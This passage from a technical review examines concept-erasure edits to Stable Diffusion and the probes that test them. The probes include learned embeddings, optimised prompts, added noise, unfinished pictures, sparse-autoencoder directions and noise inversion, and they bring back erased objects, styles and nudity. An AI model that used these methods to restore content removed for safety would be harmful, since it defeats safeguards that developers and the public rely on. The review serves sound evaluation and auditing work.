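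Because this is a least-squares problem, one can set the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and solve directly. Let the columns of $A$ be the embeddings of the erased phrases, the columns of $V$ their new outputs in the same order, and the columns of $B$ the embeddings of the preserved phrases. Then

$$W=\left(VA^{T}+W_{\text{old}}BB^{T}\right)\left(AA^{T}+BB^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed phrases cover every direction of the 768-dimensional embedding space. A short list can't do that, so Gandikota and colleagues add each coordinate axis as an extra input to preserve. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, also has a term that guarantees the inverse exists.

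In their tests on the same ten objects, UCE did much better than ESD-u. The percentages are pictures in which the classifier recognised the requested object:

| Object erased | Erased object: original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 74% | 54% | 8% | 79% | 72% | 80% |
| Garbage truck | 85% | 10% | 15% | 77% | 52% | 79% |
| French horn | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 49% | 77% |
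| Average of all ten | 78% | 13% | 3% | 78% | 63% | 80% |

These tests used prompts that named each object. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing it by 49% on the I2P prompts, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same comparison. This fits how the methods differ, since I2P prompts often lead to nudity without naming it and UCE edits only the model's response to text.

UCE can also erase only a limited number of concepts before image quality falls. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 raised FID (where lower is better) only from 14.5 to 15.1, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.4, and the images matched their prompts much less well. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to produce good images. The size of the matrices may also contribute, because a matrix that acts on 768 numbers can't in general map 1,000 phrases to arbitrary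 outputs, and each erasure forces a compromise somewhere.

### UCE in two dimensions

A small example shows what such an edit can miss. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, and so does the value that $W_V$ computes from it. The first number in the value stands for the look of a church, with its steeple and arched windows, and the second for grass. The original matrix is

$$W_{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

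The phrase to erase is "church", with embedding (1, 0), and the phrase to preserve is "village green", with embedding (0, 1). The old output for "village green" is (0.6, 0.8), which includes some church because photographs of village greens often have a church in the background. The replacement for "church" is "meadow", whose embedding (−0.6, 1) gives the output (0, 0.8), which is all grass.

The two listed embeddings have length one and are at right angles, so the bracket that needs inverting is the identity matrix. What remains is

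$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Now take a third phrase that is on neither list, "where the village holds its Sunday service", and give it the embedding (0.4, 1).

| Phrase | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| "church" (erased) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
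| "village green" (preserved) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "where the village holds its Sunday service" | (1, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.12) |

The edit removes the whole church signal from the word "church" and leaves "village green" unchanged, as specified in the lists. A test that used only the word "church" would therefore show complete erasure. But the third phrase, which had as strong a church signal as the word itself, keeps 60% of it. Its embedding is 0.4 times "church" plus "village green", so it receives only 0.4 of the change.

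The edit can also affect phrases that nobody meant to change. If "castle" had the embedding (0.9, 0), its output would go from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.72), and a picture of a castle would have a meadow instead of arched windows. Both errors happen because the edit follows directions in the space of text embeddings, which don't correspond neatly to what the pictures show.

In the real model, the coordinate axes that Gandikota and colleagues add make the first error more likely. If the axes are the only inputs to preserve and carry equal weight, any phrase whose embedding is at right angles to those of the erased phrases keeps its old output exactly, even if it describes a church. The layers that handle shape and texture are also unchanged, so they can still produce a church if they receive a church signal.

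### Attempts at more thorough removal

Gradient ascent is the bluntest alternative. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the U-Net's error falls, and gradient ascent changes them so that the error on pictures of the unwanted concept rises:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{church}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $L_{\text{church}}$ the usual training error on pictures of churches. Raising this error is meant to undo what the model learned about churches. But the error can rise without limit, and training can raise it by making the U-Net predict noise badly for every picture. The method therefore needs early stopping or simultaneous training on other pictures.

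Task vectors reverse learning in a more controlled way. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first make the model better at the concept. They fine-tune the U-Net on pictures of it with an empty caption, take the difference between the new and old weights, and subtract a multiple of it from the original:

$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{old}})$$

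If fine-tuning on images of churches moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the edit with $\alpha=1$ moves it to 0.47. Since the captions were empty, the edit doesn't depend on the word "church", and the researchers expected it to work however someone asks for a church.

They checked this on a small model of handwritten digits whose "prompt" is a list of eight numbers, few enough to search a grid of possible prompts. One edit taught the model to draw other digits in response to the prompt for zero. The search tried only five values for each number, 390,625 prompts in all, and still found one that produced a zero with very high probability. A second edit, using the task vector, made zeros much less likely across the whole grid.

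Stable Diffusion has too many possible prompts for such a search, so the researchers chose $\alpha$ for it by testing about 100 varied embeddings that made the original model draw the concept. Removing a concept thoroughly required a large $\alpha$, which damaged unrelated pictures. Leaving some layers unedited helped, but the best layers to skip varied by concept. Photographs of churches also contain stone, sky and trees, so subtracting what the model learned from them presumably also removes some of its ability to draw those things.

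Edits to a single word miss traces of the concept in the rest of the prompt. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "a church in the snow" its output for the later words also contains some information about the church. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) credits MACE (Mass Concept Erasure, 2024) with identifying these traces. MACE alters the cross-attention matrices to remove them, then trains a separate LoRA correction for each concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE merges the corrections with a closed-form calculation and can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but that training a correction for each concept takes a lot of computation.

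RECE, also from 2024, starts with an edit like UCE's. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes the method as alternating between making a closed-form edit and calculating an embedding that still leads to the concept, which the next edit also erases. RECE's developers expected the repeated search to remove ways of reaching the concept that a list of words would miss.

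In the two-dimensional example, such a search might find the phrase about the Sunday service. Adding it to the erased list, again with "meadow" as the replacement, and solving the least-squares problem again lowers the phrase's church signal from 0.60 to 0.28. It also lowers the church signal of "village green" from 0.60 to 0.32, even though that phrase is on the preserved list, because the matrix now has to fit three phrases and can fit only two exactly.

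STEREO first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for embeddings that bring it back. It keeps only those embeddings, then returns to the original model and erases the concept once against all of them, so that damage from the trial edits doesn't accumulate. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO withstood a strong embedding search that defeated other edits, but it reduced image quality.

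### Choosing what to draw instead

An edit has to give the model something else to generate when a prompt contains the erased concept. Early methods used an empty prompt, a broad category like "art", or the reverse of the concept. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring related concepts, and several later methods consider them when choosing a replacement.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), measured how far the damage from an edit spreads. The test used five groups of five similar objects, such as church, monastery, bell cote, dome and library, and the model drew 500 pictures of each object before and after each edit. Erasing one object mostly damaged others in its own group. The exceptions were the bell cote and the oboe, which almost any edit damaged. The original model already drew these two poorly, so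 weakly learned concepts may be especially fragile.

They then varied the replacement. A synonym did little damage, but the model went on drawing much the same thing. An unrelated object had a similar effect to the empty text. A close relative that was not a synonym, such as one breed of spaniel for another, preserved the other objects best in all five groups.

AGE searches for such a relative automatically. If $c_e$ is the erased concept and $c_t$ the replacement, it solves

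$$\min_{\text{new weights}}\ \max_{c_t}\ \left[\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c_t)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The search looks for a replacement concept $c_t$ that makes both terms large. It avoids synonyms of the erased concept because the model already predicts nearly the same noise for them as for the erased concept, which makes the first term small. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is disturbing, which tend to be closely related to the erased one. Training then lowers both terms, which turns the erased concept into $c_t$ and repairs the edit's damage to $c_t$. The replacement can also be a blend of several concepts.

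Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *SELECT*, where they tested different replacements for ten concepts using the same editing method. Replacements that overlapped with the target left too much of it in the pictures. Distant ones removed it more thoroughly but did the most damage to other concepts, both those close to the target and a wider range. "Siblings", which belong to the same category but exclude the target's defining features, gave the best balance. SELECT uses one sibling as the replacement and puts others on the list of concepts to preserve.

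They also found that some concepts are harder to erase than others, whatever the replacement. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much each layer weakened the concept. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the effect. For objects and artistic styles, the effect was spread across more layers, and more widely for "dog" than for "corgi". Concepts with more widely spread effects were harder to suppress and more sensitive to the choice of replacement.

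SuMa applies the same idea to narrow concepts by mapping the set of directions that represents the target onto the set that represents a similar concept. A garbage truck, for example, becomes a semi-trailer truck.

A sibling concept is a good replacement only if the features it shares with the target are harmless. Replacing one breed of spaniel with another is usually fine. But a monastery may have the same arched windows and bell tower as a church, so an edit from "church" to "monastery" could pass a classifier's test while leaving much of what a person would recognise as a church.

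### More phrasings, and pictures

Diversified Unlearning, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, replaces the single word in an existing method with many prompts. For ESD and similar methods, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c+c_a)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $c$ is a context, $c_e$ the erased concept and $c_a$ its replacement. With "in the snow" as the context, the edited model learns to respond to "a church in the snow" as the original would to "a house in the snow". The snow appears on both sides, so the training has no reason to remove it. The method can keep whatever preservation term the original one had.

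The same approach ruined UCE-type edits. The embedding of a prompt for a church in snow combines both, so redirecting all of it also changes how the model responds to snow. The equation also doesn't require the result to look like a real picture. The researchers therefore change only the tokens of the concept's name, blending each one with embeddings from other contexts. They report that their additions improved both removal and preservation in tests on celebrities, characters, objects, nudity and styles. On celebrities, removal improved by roughly half on an automated score.

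The contexts vary the words around the concept's name but always include the name. This should help with "a church in the snow", but it may not help with "where the village holds its Sunday service", which doesn't name the church. Covering such descriptions would need prompts without the word, or pictures.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, use both text and pictures. Their method, TICoE, has a language model write variations such as "gothic church" and "church tower", then mixes their embeddings:

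$$e=\sum_i w_ie_i,\qquad w_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights $w_i$ change at random during training. Because they are never negative and add up to one, every mixture lies between the phrases and should still mean some kind of church. The researchers can also add a little noise to cover the space around each mixture.

The original model also generates reference pictures of churches. TICoE encodes them into latent space, adds noise, and represents each at full, three-quarter and half size, so that the edit covers both the overall shape and the details. A small network merges the three versions into the U-Net's input grid, and the training target is the same reversed guidance as in ESD. The reference pictures provide information about what a church looks like without relying on the word, which a text-based edit can't do.

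Using pictures to erase a concept adds a risk that the model will also lose anything with a similar shape or setting. Li and colleagues give the example of removing guns while keeping cameras. Standard tests of image quality can miss such losses because most of their prompts have little to do with the erased concept, so the researchers also measured how well the model could still generate look-alikes. They report that TICoE does better on this measure than earlier methods that use pictures.

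### Removal against damage

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares ESD, UCE and MACE on version 1.4 with the same prompts and classifiers. The benchmark covers 206 concepts, 79 of them everyday objects. Some prompts name the concept, and others describe it without the name, such as a dog by its wagging tail and playful manner. The benchmark also tests unrelated concepts and those most similar to the target.

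EMMA scores the share of pictures without the erased concept. Turning those scores around gives the share in which the classifier still found the requested object:

| Model | Erased object, by name | Erased object, by long description | Unrelated objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94% | 77% | 94% | 95% |
| ESD | 10% | 38% | 88% | 75% |
| UCE | 17% | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| MACE | 1% | 30% | 92% | 79% |

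A good edit would have low numbers in the first two columns and high numbers in the last two. MACE looks nearly perfect when the prompt names the object. When the prompt is a long description, the edited model still draws the object in 30% of pictures, compared with 77% for the unedited model. MACE therefore cut the rate by about three fifths, and ESD cut it by half.

All three methods also did more damage to objects similar to the erased one than to unrelated objects. Erasing bicycles, for instance, made it harder to generate a motorbike. ESD lowered scores by about 20 points on similar objects and only 7 on unrelated ones, so a test of preservation on random objects would have missed most of the harm.

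UCE had the highest score of the three for the erased object's name but the lowest for descriptions, and it preserved similar objects best. The low score for descriptions is somewhat surprising, because UCE edits only the response to listed phrases. The descriptions probably share enough of the name's direction in embedding space for much of the edit to carry over, as 0.4 of it did in the two-dimensional example. UCE was also the fastest, at 47 seconds per object, compared with 94 seconds for MACE and about 14 minutes for ESD. ESD did worse than UCE on three of the four measures in the table, so the benchmark doesn't show a simple trade-off between removal and damage.

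The edits were less effective on unsafe content. When prompts named a category of it, the share of pictures that the detectors flagged fell from 53% to 20% with ESD, 38% with UCE and 19% with MACE. With long descriptions, it fell only from 39% to 29% with ESD, 33% with UCE and 35% with MACE. Some of the pictures still flagged may be false alarms, but ESD and MACE, the two most effective methods when prompts named the category, clearly did worse with descriptions.

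## Testing whether an edited model still has the concept

EMMA's scores come from prompts that a person might plausibly type. When such prompts stop producing bicycles, the edited model may have lost the concept, or it may still draw a bicycle for some input nobody tried. Researchers check this with probes, which are deliberate attempts to bring the concept back without changing the weights.

### Seven edits and one set of probes

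Lu and colleagues edited version 1.4 with seven methods: UCE, RECE, STEREO, both versions of ESD, a task vector and gradient ascent. Each edit removed one concept, either one of ten objects (including churches, parachutes, French horns and the tench, a fish) or the style of Van Gogh, Picasso or Andy Warhol.

Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe and generated more than 100,000 pictures in all. The first kind searched for an input that would make the edited model produce the concept, either by learning an embedding from 100 pictures of it (textual inversion) or by optimising the wording of the prompt. The second gave the model part of a picture to complete. The third added extra noise at every denoising step, so that the result could differ more from what the model would usually produce. For the fourth, the researchers made each edit stronger in stages and tracked what the model produced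 in place of the concept.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. In the "unfinished picture" test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column covers concepts that the edit was not meant to affect.

| Edit | Name only | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Extra noise | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
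|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

For comparison, the classifier recognised the object in 78% of the unedited model's pictures.

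All seven edits look successful when the prompt uses only the concept's name. A learned embedding raised the rate at which the UCE model produced the concept from 4.4% to 71.2%, nearly the unedited model's rate, and raised ESD-x's from 3.6% to 65.9%. Both methods edit only cross-attention, so the search only had to find an embedding that the edit had not redirected. With ESD-u, which edits the rest of the U-Net instead, the rate rose only to 31.8%.

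For gradient ascent, the learned embeddings still produced the object in only 0.6% of pictures. Its models also drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52.2% of the time, against 75.0% for UCE, but this general damage is not enough to explain the 0.6%. The models lost about a third of their ability to draw other things, so if that damage were the only cause, the learned embeddings should have produced the object in roughly half of the pictures.

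Earlier audits, which Shi and colleagues review, have also brought erased concepts back with altered prompts or embeddings.

### How much an embedding can supply

The 71.2% for UCE must depend heavily on what UCE left in the weights. An embedding learned from 100 pictures of parachutes may itself describe parachutes, as the embedding for the teapot did. But if that were enough to produce the object, the same kind of search with the same number of pictures should also have worked on the gradient-ascent models. It almost never did, and it rarely worked on the models edited with STEREO or the task vector.

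This comparison is helpful but not quite right. The gradient-ascent models learned about parachutes and were then edited to counteract that learning, which may leave them worse at drawing parachutes than a model that never saw any.

An easy control was possible with the unedited version 1.4. Sprigatito is a Pokémon that appeared after the model's training had ended, so the model certainly never learned it. One could learn an embedding from 100 pictures of Sprigatito and count how often a classifier recognises it in the generated images. If the rate were 5%, the embedding would supply little, and the 71.2% would be strong evidence that the edited model retained the concept. If the rate were 60%, most of the recovery could have come from the embedding. The earlier comparison of film characters did not measure such a rate.

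### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

The edits may differ so much because some make the model avoid a concept while others destroy it. In the published version of their paper, Lu and colleagues describe avoidance as interfering with how a prompt guides the picture, and destruction as reducing the unconditional likelihood of generating the concept, possibly removing it entirely.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

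$$\nabla\log P(x\mid c)=\nabla\log P(x)+\nabla\log P(c\mid x)$$

The term $\nabla\log P(x)$ pulls a noisy grid towards pictures in general, and $\nabla\log P(c\mid x)$ pulls it towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the prompt's pull, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches. Pictures of churches keep the same probability $P(x)$, and another input may still lead to them. Destruction lowers $P(x)$ for these pictures. The prompt may still pull towards churches, but the denoising ends at something nearby that the model can draw.

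A model that has only learned to avoid a concept has lost its guidance for the word and should draw varied pictures, much as it would for an empty prompt, while a model whose concept has been destroyed should keep drawing the same related concept. To test this, Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at each edit strength and measured how far their average CLIP embedding had moved from the original concept. With ESD, the pictures moved away abruptly at low edit strengths, became varied, and then changed little as the edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and the task vector, they moved away steadily and often settled on one alternative.

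This is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that a model that only avoids a concept can also replace it consistently. AGE and SELECT are designed to produce such replacements. A model that draws a monastery whenever someone types "church" would look like a case of destruction by this test, even if its ability to draw churches were fully intact.

These probes can also miss information that the model still has. Gradient ascent may raise the U-Net's error on pictures of churches by destroying what it learned about them, but the error could also rise because the U-Net still detects a church forming in the noisy grid and now pushes the picture away from it. In the second case, the network would appear to have lost the concept on most of these probes while still holding a lot of information about churches. Poor recovery therefore shows that the concept is hard to reach, but is weaker evidence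 that the information is gone.

Even the gradient-ascent models had not lost the concept completely. Optimised prompts raised their rate from 0.6% to 6.5%. In some cases, the extra noise made a gradient-ascent or STEREO model generate a church from the same prompt and starting noise with which both searches for a better input had failed.

### Edits that pass one test and fail another

Gradient ascent did well on nearly every test, while UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u did badly, which is consistent with those three avoiding the concept rather than removing it. The other three methods are harder to classify.

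With STEREO, the object still appeared in 6.3% of pictures made with a learned embedding and 1.1% of those made with extra noise. When STEREO continued a picture that the original model had started, the rate was 3.2% if the original model had run for five steps and 21.2% if it had run for ten. The low rate for learned embeddings is unsurprising, because STEREO's procedure searches for such embeddings and trains the model not to produce the concept in response to them. The procedure includes no comparable training on unfinished pictures.

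Optimised prompts reached only 7.2% against RECE, close to the figure for gradient ascent, but learned embeddings reached 58.2%. Testing only with prompts would therefore make RECE look far more thorough than ESD-u, while testing only with embeddings would reverse the ranking. The task vector resisted embeddings and unfinished pictures about equally well, but when the researchers cut a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the edited model filled it in a recognisable Van Gogh style.

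Lu and colleagues recommend using several kinds of probe, and these cases support that advice. Textual inversion was the strongest probe overall but the weakest of the four in the table against gradient ascent. The researchers also conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD-x, since several unrelated probes agree and the edits leave most of the U-Net unchanged. It is still unclear whether STEREO and the task vector rely on avoidance, partly because some of the probes are open to doubt.

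### What the testers put in

Filling a hole in a picture is the weakest test. The hole covered just under a fifth of the picture, so the researchers had supplied most of what the classifier judged. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the edited models' pictures and in 78% of the unedited model's. A parachute is still recognisable with a patch missing from its middle, so these high figures are almost no evidence of what the models retained.

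The researchers knew that the visible part of the image could inflate the result, so they calculated CLIP scores for the filled hole only. The unedited model scored 29.5 and the edited ones between 22.7 and 26.9. But gradient ascent scored 24.3 on ordinary prompts, where the classifier found the object in fewer than 1% of pictures. A picture can evidently score in the mid-twenties without showing the object, and a difference of two or three points is weak evidence. A model can also continue the edge of a roof or the direction of a brushstroke across a gap without having learned about that building or painter.

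Unfinished pictures are more informative, because the results differ so much between edits. After the original model had run the first ten steps, UCE finished with a recognisable object 62.1% of the time and gradient ascent 3.2%. Both had the same kind of head start, so most of the gap must come from the weights. It still isn't clear how much of a church is in the picture after ten steps. Having the original model finish the same pictures with an empty prompt would show how far they get without help from the word. UCE probably comes close to that already, since Lu and colleagues set it up to treat the erased word like an empty text and it leaves the rest of the U-Net alone. If so, the 62% measures how often an almost untouched U-Net can complete a half-formed object. Testing a U-Net trained without churches would show whether this depends on having learned about churches or only on being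 able to sharpen any half-formed building.

Extra noise supplies no information about the concept, which is its great advantage. The difficulty is selection. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 noisy versions and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the erased concept. If a model drew a church in 1% of independent attempts, the best of 24 would include one with a probability of

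$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\%$$

The 24 versions share a prompt and starting noise, so they are not independent and the true effect is probably smaller. The effect could still account for part of the 27.7% for ESD-u.

The researchers also compared the probe with samplers that add an ordinary amount of noise. With these, the rate was 13% for ESD-u, 20% for ESD-x and 17% for UCE, well above the figures for names in the table, which come from a sampler that adds no noise. For UCE, the probe's extra noise raised the rate by only about five more percentage points. Shi and colleagues later tried the noise probe on their own set of edited models, with one picture per attempt and no selection. It produced the concept in 4% of pictures on average, and in 9% for objects. The probe does bring concepts back, but much less often than you would expect from the best-of-24 figures. An edit that looks nearly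 perfect with one sampler can fail noticeably often with another, which matters more to ordinary users than any of the stranger probes.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an edited model some chance of drawing the concept. They assume that the model retains part of the concept, but the conclusion would hold without that assumption, because Gaussian noise gives any model some chance, however tiny, of producing every possible grid. Only the size of the chance is informative, and the proof doesn't quantify it.

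In the published version, Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to judge whether a noisy grid contained the concept, then used its gradient to nudge the grid towards a higher score at each step. This revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted the other tests. The supplied-information objection applies in full here, because the classifier has learned what churches look like and each nudge adds some of that information to the grid.

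### Adding directions from the original model

SAE-Audit, a sparse-autoencoder test that Shi and colleagues published in November 2026, shows very little about whether an edited model still has the concept. It adds one fixed direction to the model's activations and uses a random direction of equal strength as the control.

The audit covers 13 concepts and six editing methods: UCE, MACE, both versions of ESD, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure. The researchers first kept only the combinations of prompt and starting noise for which the original version 1.4 drew the concept and the edited model did not. They discarded about a fifth of the candidates because the edited model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. Of the 78 pairings of concept and method, 67 had enough usable combinations to test.

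The autoencoder learns its features from the original model alone, and the researchers look for those whose response to cats has weakened in the edited model. For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference between cat and dog prompts in the original model, $s$ the spread of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. The audit then ranks features by

$$V=A(1-R),\qquad A=\frac{|\mu_N|}{s},\qquad R=\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{ (limited to between 0 and 1)}$$

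A large $A$ means the feature reliably distinguished cats from dogs before the edit, and a small $R$ means it no longer does. Suppose a feature has $\mu_N=2.0$ and $s=0.5$, so $A$ is 4. If the difference falls to 0.2 after the edit, $R$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 3.6. If it falls only to 1.8, $R$ is 0.9 and $V$ is 0.4. The added direction is made up of the features with the highest $V$, at their original values $\mu_N$.

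Shi and colleagues counted a pairing as recovered if the share of test pictures showing the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random control, and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test. They tried two ways of choosing which U-Net blocks to intervene in. The recovered column below includes pairings recovered with either method, and the percentages come from the more successful one.

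| Kind of concept | Pairings tested | Recovered | Pictures with the concept: selected features | Pictures with the concept: plain average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 68% | 20% |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 66% | 18% |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 | 24% | 37% |
| Copyrighted characters and a logo | 20 | 9 | 17% | 4% |

The only two objects that did not come back were cats and fire hydrants, both after erasure with ESD-u. All five style recoveries were of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots of colour. The styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner stayed below the threshold under every method tested.

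This does not show that the edits removed those painters. When the researchers skipped the sparse features and added the whole average difference between the two sets of prompts (last column), the results were worse for objects but better for styles, and brushwork of all three painters returned. A style may be spread over too many features for a few dozen to capture it. Seurat is perhaps easier because a dotted surface is simple to restore. The researchers checked two of the Seurat results with "pointillism", the general name for painting in dots, as a competing label. This affected the detector's output, so the intervention may have restored dots more than Seurat's own style.

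The timing results support the same conclusion. For most concepts, adding the direction only during the first half of the denoising kept most of the effect, as expected if a picture's layout settles early. But in most of the Seurat tests, the second half mattered more. In the clearest case, adding the direction only during the second half restored the style in 88% of pictures, compared with 6% when it was added only during the first.

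### What the added direction contains

Shi and colleagues consider several explanations for why an edited model can generate a cat again after they add a direction. The edit may have weakened a pathway that still works, the added direction may bypass the damage, or the model may be building a cat from the information they put in.

In a side experiment, they took a model from which ESD-x had erased cats and prompted it for dogs. Without the cat direction, a detector found a dog in 32 of 40 pictures and a cat in 2. With the direction added, it found a dog in 20 and a cat in 29. On prompts for trucks, the same direction produced only 5 cats in 40 pictures, so the direction seems to work best when there is already an animal to turn into a cat.

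But such a direction is the same at every position in the picture, at every step and in every scene, so it cannot specify that a cat's ears sit above its eyes. If a test starts from random noise and a complete cat appears in the right place, the cat's arrangement must come from the weights or the prompt. Fur spread across a wall is much weaker evidence that the model still has the concept. The audit also produced many images of this kind, including cat fur without a cat, Spider-Man's gloved hand on a grey suit, and bicycle frames repeated until they crowded out the person in the prompt. A detector can score some of these images highly.

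Human raters are therefore a useful check. Three raters looked at pictures from a model after UCE had erased cats from it, and at pictures from the original model, with 20 pictures for each condition. They recognised a cat in 12 pictures made with the intervention, 2 made with the random control and 18 from the original model. In 10 of the pictures made with the intervention, the rest of the scene was also right. These results are fairly good evidence that the UCE model retained at least the general arrangement of an animal. They don't prove that it retained cats in particular, because it could still draw dogs, and the direction used in the intervention may have supplied what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

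The high percentages in the main results also need some discounting. The researchers call that part of the study exploratory because they had seen some test results while still making design choices, and their summary reports the better of two attempts for each pairing. For cats after UCE, it gives a recovery rate of 76%. They then rebuilt this case from public weights, fixed every choice in advance and generated pictures of new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none with the random control, which was below the 20-point margin they had set. Comparing this result with the 76% is not entirely fair, because the new test included prompts that hadn't produced a clear cat even with the original model, for which the count was only 21 of 48. Even so, the effect was real but much smaller than in the main results. In a small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, another company's image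 model, the counts were 11 of 48 with the intervention and 8 of 48 with the control, which is hardly a difference.

### Starting noise that leads to an erased concept

Rusanovsky and colleagues reasoned that a properly edited model should have no likely grid of starting noise that leads to a good picture of the erased concept. They used diffusion inversion to search for such grids in models edited by nine methods. The erased concepts were churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench, Van Gogh's style and nudity.

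They found them for every method. The measure of quality was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{M}{e}$$

where $M$ is the range of possible pixel values and $e$ is the root-mean-square error between the redrawn picture and the target. They set 25 decibels as the mark of high quality, which corresponds to an error of about 6% of the range. On their likelihood ratio, where 1 means that the erased concept's grids are as normal as those for ordinary photographs, the highest value for any edited model was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. Some ratios were below 1, so by this measure the erased concept was more normal than the photographs.

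Rusanovsky and colleagues also started the search from unrelated pictures and found at least ten different grids from which the model redrew the same target. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, since an edit would have to handle so many grids.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Several of the results look like what one would expect if the starting grids simply held the compressed pictures. Churches and Van Gogh's paintings were reproduced less accurately than parachutes, which the researchers attributed to the detail in bricks and brushstrokes. If so, quality depended on how much fine detail the target had, as it would in any compression scheme. The ten grids for one tench picture also had an average cosine distance of 0.69, or a similarity of about 0.31. Two independent random grids of this size almost always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the ten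 shared a strong common pattern, presumably that of the picture.

A noise grid's likelihood score doesn't show how often an edited model would produce the concept. The most likely grid is all zeros, and Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it produces a poor picture. Typical random grids all have roughly the same likelihood, and there are a vast number of them. The simplest way to measure what share of them produce a church is to generate pictures from random noise and count the churches. Lu and colleagues did this, prompting the edited models with the concept's name, and got churches in 0% to 4.4% of the pictures. A special grid that redraws a particular church is consistent with those rates, and wouldn't make churches more common in ordinary use.

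The test would be more informative if it also inverted pictures of something the model never learned, such as Sprigatito. If an unedited version 1.4 could redraw Sprigatito just as accurately, from equally normal noise, the results would mainly show how well the model decodes a picture from a grid, and little about which concepts it retains.

### Working out which concept was erased

All of these tests require the tester to know what the edit removed. Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026) that someone who doesn't know this can often use the weights to work it out. Their method, TRACER, needs the edited model, the public base model and a list of candidate words, and it doesn't generate any pictures.

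The idea is to subtract the base weights from the edited ones and see which words the difference affects most. For a single changed matrix with difference $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}$ and a word with embedding $x$, the basic score is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $\Delta W$. The score is the share of the change that lies along the word's direction.

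The earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, in which "church" became "meadow", shows how this works. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the scores are:

| Phrase | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "church" | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| "castle" | (0.9, 0) | 1.00 |
| "meadow" | (−0.6, 1) | 0.26 |
| "where the village holds its Sunday service" | (0.4, 1) | 0.14 |
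| "village green" | (0, 1) | 0.00 |

The erased word ranks first, but it ties with "castle" because their embeddings point in the same direction. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, so an exact tie is unlikely, though related words still overlap. TRACER reduces the overlap by giving less weight to directions that many words share. It also combines evidence from all the matrices that the edit changed. To find several erased concepts, it picks the word that explains most of the change, then the word that explains most of what is left, continuing until the leading candidate no longer stands out from the rest.

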